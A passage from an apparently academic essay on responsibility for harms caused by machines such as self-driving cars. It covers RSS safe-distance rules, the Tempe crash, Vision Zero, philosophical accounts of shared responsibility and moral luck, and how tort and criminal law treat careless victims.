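3. Treat right of way as something that others give and that you may not take.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can prevent an accident without causing another, do so.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance:

d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)}

Here d_min is the smallest safe gap between the two cars, v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The response time, ρ (rho), runs from when the front car brakes until the rear car does. During that time the rear car may still be speeding up, at a rate of at most a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_min. The front car brakes at a rate of at most b_max. If the result is negative, as it can be when the front car is much faster, the formula sets d_min to zero.

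Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². In the worst case, the front car brakes at b_max and stops after 20²/16 = 25 metres. The rear car accelerates during the response time, travelling 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaching 22 m/s. It then brakes at b_min and needs another 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The gap must therefore be at least 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, which takes 2.8 seconds to cover at 20 m/s.

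Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows the rule will never hit the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. The rear car starts at a safe distance. If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must begin braking within the response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The safe-distance formula allows for the worst that can happen in the meantime, so the cars cannot collide. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes too small. The proof extends to several lanes and to junctions, and implies that no collisions would happen if everyone followed the rules.

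### How the model assigns blame

Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a situation is dangerous when the distance between two road users is less than the safe minimum. Each must then make a "proper response", such as braking at a certain rate. If they collide, whoever failed to do so is responsible. An investigator can determine this from a record of positions, speeds and accelerations alone.

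The proper response for the car in front is to brake no harder than b_max. In the example above, suppose its driver brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 and stops after 20 metres. A rear car that kept the minimum gap and braked at only 4 m/s² would hit it at about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h), and the front driver would be responsible. But if the rear car can brake at 8 m/s², the fifth rule requires it to do so, because it would then stop with 25 metres to spare and endanger nobody else. As under Rule 17, the driver with priority has to act on someone else's error.

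The third rule limits priority in the same way. A car with a green light must still brake for one that is stuck in the junction, if there is enough distance to stop. Similarly, a car may pass at normal speed while a pedestrian waits at a red light, but it must stop if she steps out when it is far enough away to do so. If she steps out closer than that and the car hits her, the car is not responsible.

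In the Tempe crash, the radar on Uber's car detected Herzberg about 107 metres away. With the parameters above, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 79 metres to stop for a person standing in its path. Herzberg did not have priority, but on these figures the car had room to stop and would have been responsible for failing to brake.

But a braking rule alone would not have saved her, because the software misjudged what she was and where she was going. The proof in RSS covers the decisions a car makes when it has an accurate picture of the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat errors of perception separately, and propose using at least two independent systems to detect each object. Sartor and colleagues also assume that the sensors are correct. A car could therefore apply every rule correctly to a false picture of the road, and its designer could still be negligent for building a system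 with poor perception.

Even with accurate perception, sometimes nobody is to blame under the model. Suppose one car follows another at a safe distance, and a third is stationary further ahead, hidden from view. The middle car swerves at the last moment and the rear car hits the stationary one. The rear car was permitted to assume that the car ahead was driving properly, so it is not responsible. The car that swerved drove improperly, but it was not part of the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it is unclear whether it can be blamed. This apparent responsibility gap arises because the model compares road users two at a time. Ordinary negligence law can hold a driver responsible for a crash she caused without touching anyone.

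### Adoption and criticism

In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) describes the rules of responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) as contracts that each road user keeps and may assume the others keep too. He concludes that a vehicle is not responsible for an accident as long as it follows the RSS principles. He argues that this addresses a commercial problem, because manufacturers face unexpected liability when the limits of their responsibility are uncertain. He reports that people working on industry standards often advocate RSS, especially in the work on IEEE 2846, a standard from an international engineering association. Programmers have also released some of the rules as a software library for use with driving simulators.

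Hasuo is more cautious about the proofs. Each one covers one kind of situation, and there are a huge number of situations. It is also hard to prove that a car's software obeys the rules when much of it was trained on data. He therefore favours RSS as a safety layer, in which a complex program normally drives the car and a simple one takes over when the gap is about to become unsafe. This protects people in the situations the rules cover but gives no assurance in others.

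In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) translated part of RSS into a logic of obligation, which represents what someone ought to do as well as what will happen. They left out the rules about limited visibility and preventable accidents because they found them too vague. They also noticed that the rule against taking the right of way needs a second rule requiring someone to give it, because otherwise traffic stops.

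Shea-Blymyer and Abbas mainly object that RSS requires a car to keep its own distance from each other road user but not to consider what happens between the others. If a driver brakes repeatedly for no reason, the car behind her may have to do the same, and a third car may run into it. RSS does not hold her responsible as long as she keeps her own distances and doesn't brake too hard. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue that this amounts to permission to facilitate accidents between other people, and they repeat the criticism in a longer paper, *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021). Their logical analysis shows that RSS doesn't prohibit such driving, but not that cars following RSS would often drive this way. Still, the omission matters a good deal if compliance is supposed to prove that a car was blameless.

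In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023), Cosner, Chen and colleagues object that RSS and similar methods rely on worst-case or fixed assumptions about other drivers, which don't hold in practice. They use records of human driving to estimate how much each road user does to keep a situation safe. Their model gives each road user a number, which is positive if they carry more than an equal share of the responsibility and negative if they carry less. The numbers must add up to at least zero, so that if one road user does less, the others make up for it.

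This should help a car predict who will give way, but it is less helpful for deciding who ought to. If cyclists tend to swerve away from lorries that pass too close, the records will show that cyclists carry a large share of the responsibility. A court would ask whether the lorry drivers had any right to make them swerve.

### Does following the rules clear the machine?

The claim that a compliant car is never at fault depends heavily on the numbers in the formula. Changing one assumption at a time, with both cars still at 20 m/s, gives these results:

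| Assumption | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| Original values | 56.5 m |
| Rear car responds in 0.3 s instead of 1 s | 34.1 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 36.3 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 61.5 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 81.5 m |

A car following at 40 metres would therefore be at fault under the original values, but not if its designer could show that it responds in 0.3 seconds, an example value from Hasuo. This is acceptable, because a car that reacts faster can follow more closely with the same degree of safety. But the designer has then used the faster reaction to save road space, when it could have kept the longer gap and made the car safer than a human driver.

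Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that regulators should set the parameters, because the parameters determine what each driver may assume about everyone else. They acknowledge that a high value for b_max covers more real emergencies but makes cars keep such long gaps that traffic no longer flows normally. The mathematics cannot determine how much delay is acceptable for a given reduction in risk. If a manufacturer chooses the values itself, compliance shows only that the car met the manufacturer's own idea of reasonable care. Compliance is much better evidence that the car imposed only a risk society had accepted when a public authority has chosen the values after an open debate.

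Even a public authority may choose badly or favour one group. RSS sets priority by the type of road. Pedestrians have priority on a typical residential street, but on some roads with a pavement, cars may drive as if nobody will suddenly run out. These priorities follow existing customs, which in many places developed to keep cars moving. A pedestrian who has to walk a long way to the nearest crossing bears much of the burden of such a rule and gets little of the benefit. A designer who follows the rule is not to blame for its unfairness, but can't treat the rule as proof that the pedestrian accepted the risk.

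A harder problem arises when people break the rules predictably. RSS lets a car drive on the assumption that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not jump out, because otherwise cars would have to crawl past every parked van. A human driver can make the same argument. She passes a given van once and knows little about who might be behind it. But a company with thousands of cars on the same streets may have records showing that people step out at a particular bus stop several times a week. It would then know of a specific danger and could easily make every car slow down there.

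The principle of trust was never meant to cover this case. Under the German exception for typical violations, a human driver who knew as much as the company does could not rely on it, and the Austrian exception near schools rests on similar reasoning. Uber, which expected jaywalkers, could hardly have relied on the principle either. Compliance with the traffic rules can show that a machine drove correctly in the last few seconds before a collision, but not that its designer and operator used what they knew when they decided where and how fast it should drive.

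### Vision Zero

Sweden bases its road safety policy on the opposite assumption, that people will make mistakes and the road system must allow for them. The Swedish parliament approved the policy, called Vision Zero, in October 1997. It aims to prevent all deaths and serious injuries on the roads. Road users must still follow the rules, but the people who design and run the system are ultimately responsible for its safety. If road users fail to follow the rules because they don't know them, are unwilling to follow them or are unable to, the designers must take further steps to prevent deaths and serious injuries.

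In practice this has meant low speed limits in towns and barriers that separate cars from bicycles and oncoming traffic. Sweden has also built about 1,500 kilometres of three-lane road, where the middle lane alternates between the two directions for overtaking. A driver who drifts out of her lane is just as careless on a road with a central barrier, but she is much less likely to kill somebody. The Swedish approach still holds her responsible for the mistake, but it also places a duty on those who could foresee it, and a designer who neglects that duty may deserve blame as well.

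Taken literally, the policy demands too much. One of its principles is that life and health can never be exchanged for other benefits, but any society that lets cars move faster than walking pace makes such an exchange. The duty to respond to predictable mistakes doesn't depend on that principle. It applies whenever a mistake is foreseeable and a reasonable measure would make it less harmful. Tempe took such a measure when it removed the misleading brick pattern, but only after Herzberg's death.

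When setting speeds, the designer of a self-driving car resembles a road designer more than a driver, because one decision governs every journey the cars make. Suppose a child runs out from behind a van 10 metres in front of a car that responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². At 30 km/h the car stops after about 7 metres and the child is unhurt. At 50 km/h it is still travelling at about 36 km/h when it hits the child. If the legal limit is 50 km/h and the rules don't require the car to slow down in case someone runs out, it has followed them at either speed.

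## Whether a victim's precautions change the originator's culpability

A victim's fault does not automatically make the originator less to blame. A child who runs out from behind a van without looking has helped to cause the collision, but the people who set the car's speed may be no less responsible for it. Inferring that they must be less responsible treats responsibility as a fixed quantity, so that a larger share for one person leaves less for everyone else. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls this the "pie fallacy". The mistake is easy to make because people often talk of apportioning responsibility or shifting it from one person to another.

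### Why responsibility is not a pie

In 1985, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman accepted that several people can be responsible for the same harm, but denied that any of them is less responsible merely because the others are responsible too. Otherwise a murderer could reduce his own responsibility by inviting friends to join in. *Who Is Responsible* uses a more extreme example, Shirley Jackson's story about a village that stones someone to death. If the blame were divided equally among the 300 or so villagers, each would have about 1/300 of it, and nobody would be responsible for a murder.

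A person can be fully responsible without being solely responsible. *Moral Responsibility for Another's Free Intentional Action* describes a man who causes his enemy's death through a gunman who acts freely. The man and the gunman can both be fully blameworthy for the killing, in the sense that neither has an excuse and each deserves blame in proportion to the wrong he intended or foresaw.

Kaiserman's alternative to the pie is Individualism, the principle that how responsible someone is for an outcome depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the relation between them. Other people can still affect those facts. If somebody slips a man a drug that makes him violent, he isn't responsible for the injuries he inflicts, because he has no control over himself. But he would be no more responsible if a brain disease had made him violent and nobody else were to blame.

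Kaiserman thinks a person's responsibility for an outcome depends on how much their conduct contributed to it, how freely they acted, and whether they could have foreseen that kind of outcome. A victim's carelessness can make a designer less responsible only by changing one of these. It may change how much the design contributed to the injury, and if the designer had good reason to expect people to take more care, the injury was harder to foresee. It can't change how freely the designer acted, because the designer finished the work long before the accident.

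### One bullet or two

Kaiserman applies the principle to three shootings, adapted from a puzzle that Bernstein poses in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*:

- One Assassin: A shoots V, and the bullet kills him.
- Two Assassins: A and B shoot V at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him.
- Hardy Victim: A and B both shoot V, but he is so tough that it takes two bullets to kill him. Neither assassin knows this.

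A does the same thing with the same intention in every case. Zimmerman and Kaiserman agree that A is as responsible for the death in Two Assassins as in One Assassin, because B's bullet did not weaken the effect of A's.

Cases like Two Assassins happen in real life. In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) describe the end of a siege in London, when three police marksmen shot a drunk barrister who was aiming a gun at the police. He had wounds to the brain, heart and liver, any of which could have killed him. Each marksman could truthfully say that the barrister would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that none of them killed him. An inquest found that all three had fired lawfully, so they were responsible for the death but not culpable.

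In Hardy Victim, Zimmerman holds that A is still fully responsible, while Kaiserman holds that A is only partly responsible, because A's bullet could not have killed V without the other one. Kaiserman's view differs from the pie because it does not depend on B's guilt. On this view, A would be just as responsible if the second bullet had come from a gun on a shelf that went off by itself.

Some people have the opposite intuition, that A is more responsible in Hardy Victim than in Two Assassins. Bernstein explains its appeal with the example of a weapon that launches at a group of children only if five soldiers all press their buttons. One soldier refuses, and that alone saves the children. Each soldier's choice therefore seems to matter more than it would if any one button could launch the weapon.

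The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern devised a measure that fits this intuition, and Lagnado and colleagues build on it. The measure gives each person a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person. In Hardy Victim, the death already depends on A, so N is 0 and A scores 1. In Two Assassins, the death depends on A only if B doesn't fire, so N is 1 and A scores 1/2. Each of the three police marksmen would score 1/3.

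| | One Assassin | Two Assassins | Hardy Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | Full | Full | Full |
| Kaiserman | Full | Full | Partial |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Kaiserman objects that this measure commits the pie fallacy, because every extra marksman lowers the others' scores. The measure also handles unequal contributions poorly. Suppose it takes ten units of a chemical to kill the fish in a river, and one factory releases nine units and another releases one. If either factory had released nothing, the fish would have survived, so both score 1, although most people would hold the first far more responsible. Bernstein takes neither side and concludes that "cause" has more than one meaning here, with no clear rule for choosing between them.

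An accident that needs both a faulty machine and a careless victim resembles Hardy Victim. On Kaiserman's view, but not Zimmerman's, the victim's carelessness may make the designer less responsible for the injury. But Kaiserman allows that A may deserve as much blame in Hardy Victim as in One Assassin, since A believed that one bullet would be enough and had no control over V's toughness. Similarly, an engineer who skips a safety test doesn't know whether the person the machine eventually hits will be careful. The dispute is therefore about outcome responsibility, and it gives no reason to think the engineer is less culpable.

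### Sharing out a loss

Compensation divides a fixed loss. If an accident costs the victim $80,000 and the manufacturer pays $56,000, either someone else pays the other $24,000 or the victim bears it. A court therefore has to compare the parties, and it may express the result as a percentage of fault, which is easy to mistake for a measure of culpability. Suppose the same defect injures two pedestrians, and the court awards the careful one her whole loss and the careless one 70 percent of his. The manufacturer made a single design decision, and the second pedestrian's carelessness does not make it more excusable.

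A duty to pay compensation does not always require culpability. Steel, in *Culpability and Compensation*, notes that an English court can make someone pay for injuries he inflicted during a schizophrenic episode, as long as the illness did not entirely remove his responsibility. Steel also discusses the German jurist Thomasius, who argued in the early eighteenth century that if people may injure an insane attacker in self-defence, they may also take money from him afterwards for the damage he did, because he is equally innocent in both cases. Steel defends the comparison, but accepts that a state might reasonably choose to compensate some of these victims itself.

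Kaiserman argues in *Partial Liability* (2017) that compensation, too, should be owed only to the degree that the defendant's wrong contributed to the loss. If a manufacturer's carelessness and a freak gust of wind contributed equally to an injury, the manufacturer would pay for half of it and the victim would bear the rest, despite having done nothing careless. Many people would think it fairer for the manufacturer to pay the whole sum, since only the manufacturer was at fault.

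### The precaution a victim neglects

In his argument about Hardy Victim, Zimmerman notes that A's bullet in One Assassin could not have killed V if there had been a wall between them or if V had worn a bulletproof vest. Nobody thinks A is less responsible because V had no vest. Zimmerman sees no reason to treat B's shot differently, since it is just one more condition of the death. By the same reasoning, a pedestrian's failure to look is one more condition of a collision, like the position of a parked van.

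Kaiserman replies that people don't treat all conditions alike. An investigator who asks what started a house fire will mention the dropped cigarette and ignore the oxygen in the room. The philosopher J.L. Mackie used the term "causal field" for what people take for granted in such an inquiry. He thought that in questions of responsibility, people take for granted whatever they regard as normal or proper. V's lack of a bulletproof vest is therefore part of the causal field, since people don't normally wear one, while B's shot counts as a cause because a second assassin doesn't normally fire at the same moment.

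On this view, rules about expected care help decide whether a victim's omission counts as a cause at all. An example is the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Scott v. St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway Company* (1906). The general rule was that travellers had to look and listen for trains before crossing a railway, and that failing to do so was negligent in itself. But if an ordinarily prudent person might not have expected a train, the jury had to decide whether the traveller had been negligent. The danger from the train is the same in both cases, but a traveller who doesn't look departs from what is normal only if a sensible person would have looked.

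Customs also differ between countries. Australian law requires cyclists to wear helmets, while most cyclists in the Netherlands ride without them. Suppose the same model of self-driving car, with the same defect, knocks down a cyclist without a helmet in each country, and a helmet would have prevented both head injuries. On Kaiserman's account, an Australian might say that the missing helmet was partly the cause, and a Dutch person might say that the car simply caused the injury. They could agree about what happened and differ only in what they take for granted. This is a plausible account of how people talk about causes, but the designer made the same mistake in both cases, so it would be strange if the designer deserved less blame for the injury in Australia.

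"Normal" is also ambiguous. It can mean what usually happens, how something functions when nothing is wrong with it, or what the rules allow. If half the people at a junction cross while looking at their phones, not looking is normal in the sense of being common, but it is still careless. Kaiserman says that people tend to take for granted whatever is normal in at least one of these senses, which gives no firm answer when the senses conflict. For a designer, how common the habit is matters more than whether it breaks a rule, as under the German exception for typical violations.

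Kaiserman gives another pair of cases to show that someone else's fault is not what makes a person less responsible. A plants a bomb outside V's house and lights the fuse, but it fizzles out. It is then relit, in one case by another enemy of V's and in the other by lightning. Kaiserman thinks A is less responsible for V's death in both cases than if the fuse had burned normally, because A's lighting the fuse was not enough to kill V.

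The same reasoning applies to two pedestrians who step in front of a car with a faulty sensor, one because he isn't looking and the other because she is fainting. Both events depart from the normal, so on Kaiserman's account both could reduce the designer's responsibility for the injury. Yet a court would reduce only the inattentive man's compensation, because fainting isn't careless.

In *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, Vallentyne (2010) instead measures responsibility by how much a choice raised the chance of the outcome. Someone who punctures a sound tyre is more responsible for the flat than someone who punctures a badly worn one, which might well have gone flat anyway. Suppose a defect raises a machine's chance of hitting a careful pedestrian from 1 to 2 in 100,000 crossings, and its chance of hitting an inattentive one from 2 to 6 in 100,000. By this measure, the designer is more responsible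 when the machine hits the inattentive pedestrian, because the defect increased his risk more. But if a pedestrian runs out so suddenly that almost any car would have hit him, the defect adds little to his risk, and the designer is hardly responsible for the injury.

This seems a better guide to the designer's part in the injury than counting the victim's faults. It explains why a victim's carelessness makes the designer less responsible in only some cases. It also requires an estimate of how a machine without the defect would have performed, which investigators can often test. In the Tempe crash, for example, Volvo's simulations with its factory braking system gave a rough idea of how much Uber's decision to disable it had mattered.

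### The precaution that works

Suppose a self-driving car with a badly designed sensor fails to brake for a pedestrian, who sees it coming and jumps clear. On the next street, a car of the same model fails in the same way and kills an old man who can't move fast enough. Both failures result from the same bad decision by the designer. Does the designer deserve more blame than if the old man had also jumped clear?

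Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) defines moral luck as a case where someone can correctly be judged for something that depends significantly on factors beyond their control. Bernard Williams, who introduced the term, expected it to sound like a contradiction. He and Thomas Nagel made the problem famous in two 1976 papers.

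The word "correctly" matters because nobody doubts that people treat someone as open to moral judgment despite the luck, and the philosophical question is whether they are right to. Nagel's own definition, which *In Defense of Moral Luck* quotes, requires only that people "continue to treat" the person that way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard example in which two otherwise conscientious drivers forget to have their brakes checked. Both sets of brakes fail, but only one driver finds a child in the way. Many people would blame that driver more. Bernstein, in *Moral Luck and Deviant Causation*, traces such cases to a conflict between the common beliefs that people are responsible only for what they control and that they are responsible only for what they actually cause. These beliefs conflict because people never entirely control what they cause.

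The same problem arises in law. Zipursky notes in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck* that criminal law has traditionally punished a murderer more severely than someone who fires the same shot and happens to miss. Similarly, a negligent driver who injures nobody owes no compensation. The pedestrian who jumps clear therefore saves the designer from having to pay compensation, even though the design is no safer.

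Adam Smith tried to avoid the problem by saying that people deserve praise or blame only for what they intend. Vallentyne takes a similar view of responsibility in the strictest sense. If two people throw rocks at a window and a gust of wind makes one of them miss, they are equally to blame, because the gust doesn't reflect the agency of either. Vallentyne adds that people can be responsible in a broader sense for the results of their choices, and that this sense is the relevant one for compensation, so the person whose rock hit the window has to pay for it.

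One difficulty with Smith's reply is that luck affects people's intentions as well as the results of their actions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. An engineer who has never worked to an impossible deadline is lucky not to have been tempted to skip a safety test. If people deserve no blame for anything that luck has influenced, it is hard to see how anyone could deserve blame.

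This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to remove every kind of luck from moral judgment, but it does not justify making the engineer's culpability depend on how fast a pedestrian can jump out of the way. The engineer decided to skip the test, whatever led to that decision, but did not decide whether the pedestrian would jump in time.

Zimmerman distinguishes how many things a person is to blame for from how much blame they deserve. On this view, the designer whose car kills the old man is to blame for a death as well as a bad design. If the man had jumped clear, the designer would be to blame only for the design but would deserve just as much blame. This explains why the old man's family can demand an apology that nobody would be owed if he had escaped.

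The pedestrian's jump can still affect the designer's culpability later. If the designer studies the car's records and learns that the pedestrian had to jump out of the way, leaving the sensor unchanged is worse than it was before, because the designer now knows about the danger. A designer who could easily have checked the records but never did is culpable in much the same way.

Successful precautions also make machines look safer than they are. If nine out of ten pedestrians jump clear when a car fails to brake, the company's injury figures will include only a tenth of the failures. A company that cites those figures as proof of careful design is taking credit for the pedestrians' alertness. Near misses are better evidence of how well the machine performs.

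Sometimes a precaution causes the injury. In the English case of *Jones v. Boyce* (1816), part of a stagecoach's harness broke, and a passenger who feared that the coach would overturn jumped off and broke his leg. The coach did not overturn, so he would have been safer in his seat. The court nevertheless held that he could recover compensation if jumping was a reasonable response to the danger that the coach owner's negligence had created. Kaiserman argues that jumping is the normal thing to do when there is no reasonable alternative, so it doesn't weaken the link between the original fault and the injury. A pedestrian who breaks an ankle while leaping away from a self-driving car could make the same argument.

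### Taking the victim as found

Victims also differ in ways unrelated to how careful they are. Under a long-established legal rule, a victim's unusual vulnerability does not reduce the wrongdoer's liability. A person who negligently knocks over a man with brittle bones has to pay for all his fractures, even if most people would only have been bruised.

English courts have extended this rule beyond physical weakness. In *R v. Blaue* (1975), a man stabbed a young Jehovah's Witness, who died after refusing on religious grounds a blood transfusion that would probably have saved her. The Court of Appeal upheld his manslaughter conviction without asking whether her refusal was reasonable. It held that he had to take her beliefs, as well as her body, as he found them.

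The thin-skull rule complicates Kaiserman's account of normality. Brittle bones are abnormal in the statistical sense, so they could count as a second cause of the fractures. But the law treats them as part of the background, because nobody has a duty to be robust. A careless pedestrian is different, because people can reasonably expect her to look where she is going. *Blaue* is harder to fit into the account, because refusing life-saving treatment is an unusual choice, yet the court did not count it against the victim.

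The rule that wrongdoers must take their victims as they find them affects liability far more than culpability. Someone who carelessly bumps into a stranger is no more to blame if the stranger turns out to have brittle bones. Bernstein calls luck in how much a person's act contributes to an outcome "proportionality luck", and V's toughness in Hardy Victim is an example. Frailty is a related kind of luck, because it can turn a slight push into the main cause of a serious injury.

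This excuse is much weaker if the wrongdoer knows that frail people are likely to be involved. The designer of a robot that lifts care-home residents can't reasonably set its grip for a healthy adult. If the grip breaks a resident's arm, the designer is culpable for ignoring a weakness common among the people the robot would handle. A designer of warehouse robots who made the same assumption might not be culpable.

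### Flax beside the railway

An originator's culpability may depend on the care they expect other people to take, even if it doesn't depend on the care those people actually take. The principle of trust works this way on the road. But this doesn't mean that people who create a danger are entitled to expect others to protect themselves against every fault in it. The American courts considered this problem in a case about a fire beside a railway.

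The LeRoy Fibre Company made tow, a coarse fibre, from flax straw in the village of Grand Meadow, Minnesota. It set up its factory some years after the railway arrived, and stored the straw on its own land beside the line, in about 230 stacks of at least three tons each. On April 2, 1907, a stack about 85 feet from the centre of the track caught fire in a high wind, and all the stacks burned. There was evidence that the crew of a passing locomotive had started the fire by carelessly letting the engine throw out large quantities of sparks and live cinders.

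The jury found that the engineer had been negligent, and that the company had too, by stacking such flammable material so close to the line. Minnesota law at the time barred plaintiffs from recovering anything if their own fault had contributed to the harm, so the company got nothing. The verdict illustrates the difference between liability and culpability. The company's carelessness defeated its claim, but the jury had not decided that it made the engineer any less negligent.

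The company appealed, and the appeals court asked the U.S. Supreme Court for guidance. In *Le Roy Fibre Company v. Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul Railway* (1914), Justice Joseph McKenna held for the majority that the owner's right to use its land could not depend on somebody else's wrongdoing. The owner had to accept the risks of a carefully run railway, but not those of a negligent one. McKenna pointed out that sparks can set fire to houses as well as straw, so if owners had to guard against careless train crews, people might lose the right to compensation for houses and farms near any railway.

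The railway's lawyers had argued that a ruling like this would make it profitable to stack unwanted goods beside the track and claim compensation when they burned. But an owner who wanted a fire would still have to wait for a negligent train crew, and a court could deal with deliberate fraud in other ways. The argument is stronger when the danger is obvious. Someone who sees a malfunctioning machine coming and stands in its way has little basis for complaining that the designer should have built it better.

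Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, joined by the Chief Justice, agreed that people are generally entitled to assume that their neighbours won't be negligent. But he thought that who should bear the loss depended on how close the flax was to the trains. If it was so close that even a well-managed train was likely to set fire to it, the owner should bear the loss, whether or not this particular train was well managed. Holmes wrote that nobody would think it prudent to stack flax five feet from the engines, or imprudent to stack it half a mile away. He would have left it to a jury to decide whether 70 feet was too close.

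Holmes's reason was partly practical. Careful crews cannot prevent all sparks, and it is very hard to tell afterwards whether a given spark was avoidable. Self-driving cars raise the same difficulty when investigators cannot tell whether a better-designed system would have stopped in time.

Both opinions distinguish between precautions that people need even around a well-designed machine and those they need only around a badly designed one. Even an excellent car cannot stop instantly, so its designer may generally expect adults to look before they cross a road. The designer may not expect them to wear reflective clothing in daylight to make up for the car's poor cameras. In Tempe, Herzberg should have yielded to any car, however well designed, but nobody crossing a road has a duty to move in a way that a car's software can classify.

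*Le Roy Fibre* was about property and money, so it doesn't settle what makes a person culpable. Its reasoning also barely addresses an originator who knows other people are being careless. An engineer who notices dry straw beside the line on a windy day has more reason to control the sparks, even if nobody should have put the straw there.

The relevant knowledge for the designer of a machine used in public is usually statistical. Suppose a car's sensor fails once in every 10,000 encounters with pedestrians. Pedestrians who are looking avoid being hit in nine out of ten of these failures, while those who are not looking are always hit. A million encounters will produce 100 failures. If everybody looks, the car will hit about 10 people. If 5 percent of pedestrians don't look, it will hit 14.5 on average, because the 95 failures involving attentive people will cause 9.5 collisions and the other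 5 failures will cause 5.

A designer who assumes that everybody looks therefore underestimates the danger by almost a third. If the designer could easily have discovered that 5 percent of people don't look, the assumption was careless. The designer's culpability depends on the decision to release a car that would hit 14 or 15 people, and on the reasons for that decision, not on whether the person hit in a particular collision was looking.

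The rival view, that it is worse to endanger people who have taken care, is partly right. A factory robot that injures only workers who climb over its safety fence is less objectionable than one whose arm swings out beyond the fence, because workers can avoid the first danger by following the rules. A designer who knowingly accepts the second danger leaves people no way to protect themselves. But this difference is between the designs, and it exists before anyone is hurt. If the arm that swings beyond the fence strikes a worker who was climbing over it, the designer is no less culpable for having exposed all the others.

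### Careless victims in criminal law

In criminal law, a victim's carelessness is generally no defence. A thief who takes a bicycle is guilty whether or not the owner locked it. Arizona prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide even though Herzberg had failed to yield.

Criminal law generally doesn't treat a victim's carelessness as reducing the offender's guilt, for several reasons. Harel (1994), in *Efficiency and Fairness in Criminal Law*, notes that the traditional justifications of punishment (deterrence, retribution and rehabilitation) all focus on the offender. Unlike a court awarding compensation, a criminal court also doesn't have to divide a loss between the parties, so giving a careless driver a shorter sentence doesn't transfer any of the punishment to the pedestrian. And criminal law can punish people for creating a risk, so a dangerous driver may be guilty even if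 pedestrians avoid being hit.

Harel nevertheless finds it puzzling that criminal law has no general principle of comparative fault. He argues that it should adopt one, and that it already applies the idea in some cases. In an earlier version of the article, he called ignoring the victim's conduct both inefficient and unfair. The efficiency argument is that victims can often prevent crimes easily, and the law might encourage them to do so by protecting them less if they don't. This is more plausible for bicycle theft than for serious injury. Pedestrians already have a strong reason to avoid being hit, and few would take more care because their carelessness might shorten a driver's sentence.

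Vera Bergelson, a law professor at Rutgers University, has proposed a formal defence that could relieve defendants of all or part of their criminal liability if the victims had reduced their own right not to be harmed. People can reduce this right voluntarily, by consenting to the harm, or involuntarily, by attacking the rights of others without justification. Bergelson argues that the same idea explains why criminal law already recognises consent, self-defence and provocation, and Rutgers University-Newark quotes her as saying that criminal law should "integrate victims into its theory of liability". Under her proposal, a court would also consider the importance of the rights on each side, and each party's culpability and contribution to the harm.

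The proposal would barely help most people who injure a careless victim. A pedestrian who forgets to look hasn't consented to being hit, and she isn't attacking anybody. If she takes a driver's right of way, she infringes a right, but a very minor one compared with her own right to life. Bergelson's own test would therefore seem to give the driver, or the designer of a self-driving car, a small reduction at most.

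Bergelson also argues that offenders should be punished only for the harm they caused, not for the harm that victims caused themselves. This works well when the harm can be divided, as when a driver breaks a cyclist's leg and the cyclist later makes it worse by ignoring medical advice, but badly for a single death that both people helped cause. There it seems to assume that each person caused a separate part of the death, which is the pie fallacy again. Kaiserman's view of Hardy Victim might support some reduction in responsibility for the outcome, but a sentence should also reflect the offender's culpability, which may not have changed.

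Heidi Hurd, a law professor at the University of Illinois, replied to the proposal in *Blaming the Victim* (2005). Many lawyers and victims' advocates are reluctant to blame victims under any circumstances. Critics also worry that such a defence would in effect penalise victims for ordinary negligence, which is rarely a crime. It could also treat offenders more leniently for harming people who are bad at protecting themselves. Someone who robs drunk people because they are easy targets is, if anything, more culpable than someone who robs at random.

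Even without a special defence, a victim's carelessness can prevent a conviction for causing a death. If a driver is looking at her phone when she hits a pedestrian, but an attentive driver would have hit him too, her negligence didn't cause his death and she should not be guilty of negligent homicide. The same would apply to a designer who had disabled a car's emergency brakes, if working brakes could not have slowed the car in time.

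## How the law counts a victim's carelessness

A victim's carelessness matters much more in a claim for compensation than in a prosecution. A pedestrian who steps into the road without looking may recover all, part or none of her loss from the driver who hits her, depending on the law where the accident happens.

Contributory fault differs slightly from a driver's negligence. As Dietrich and Field (2017) explain in *The 'Reasonable Tort Victim'*, a driver owes other people a duty to take care, but a pedestrian owes no such duty to herself and must take care only as a condition of claiming full compensation. Courts still judge her conduct much as they judge the driver's, by considering how likely and serious the harm was, how burdensome a precaution would have been and how valuable her purpose was. For example, an adult who runs in front of a car is at fault if she is chasing a ball but not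 if she is rescuing a toddler.

Jansen (2012) writes in *Contributory Negligence (Contributory Conduct or Activity)* that in European legal systems, it also matters whether the defendant was entitled to expect the victim to take the precaution. A thief can never complain that the owner was inattentive, and a lawyer who gives bad advice can't argue that the client should have spotted the mistake.

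### The complete bar

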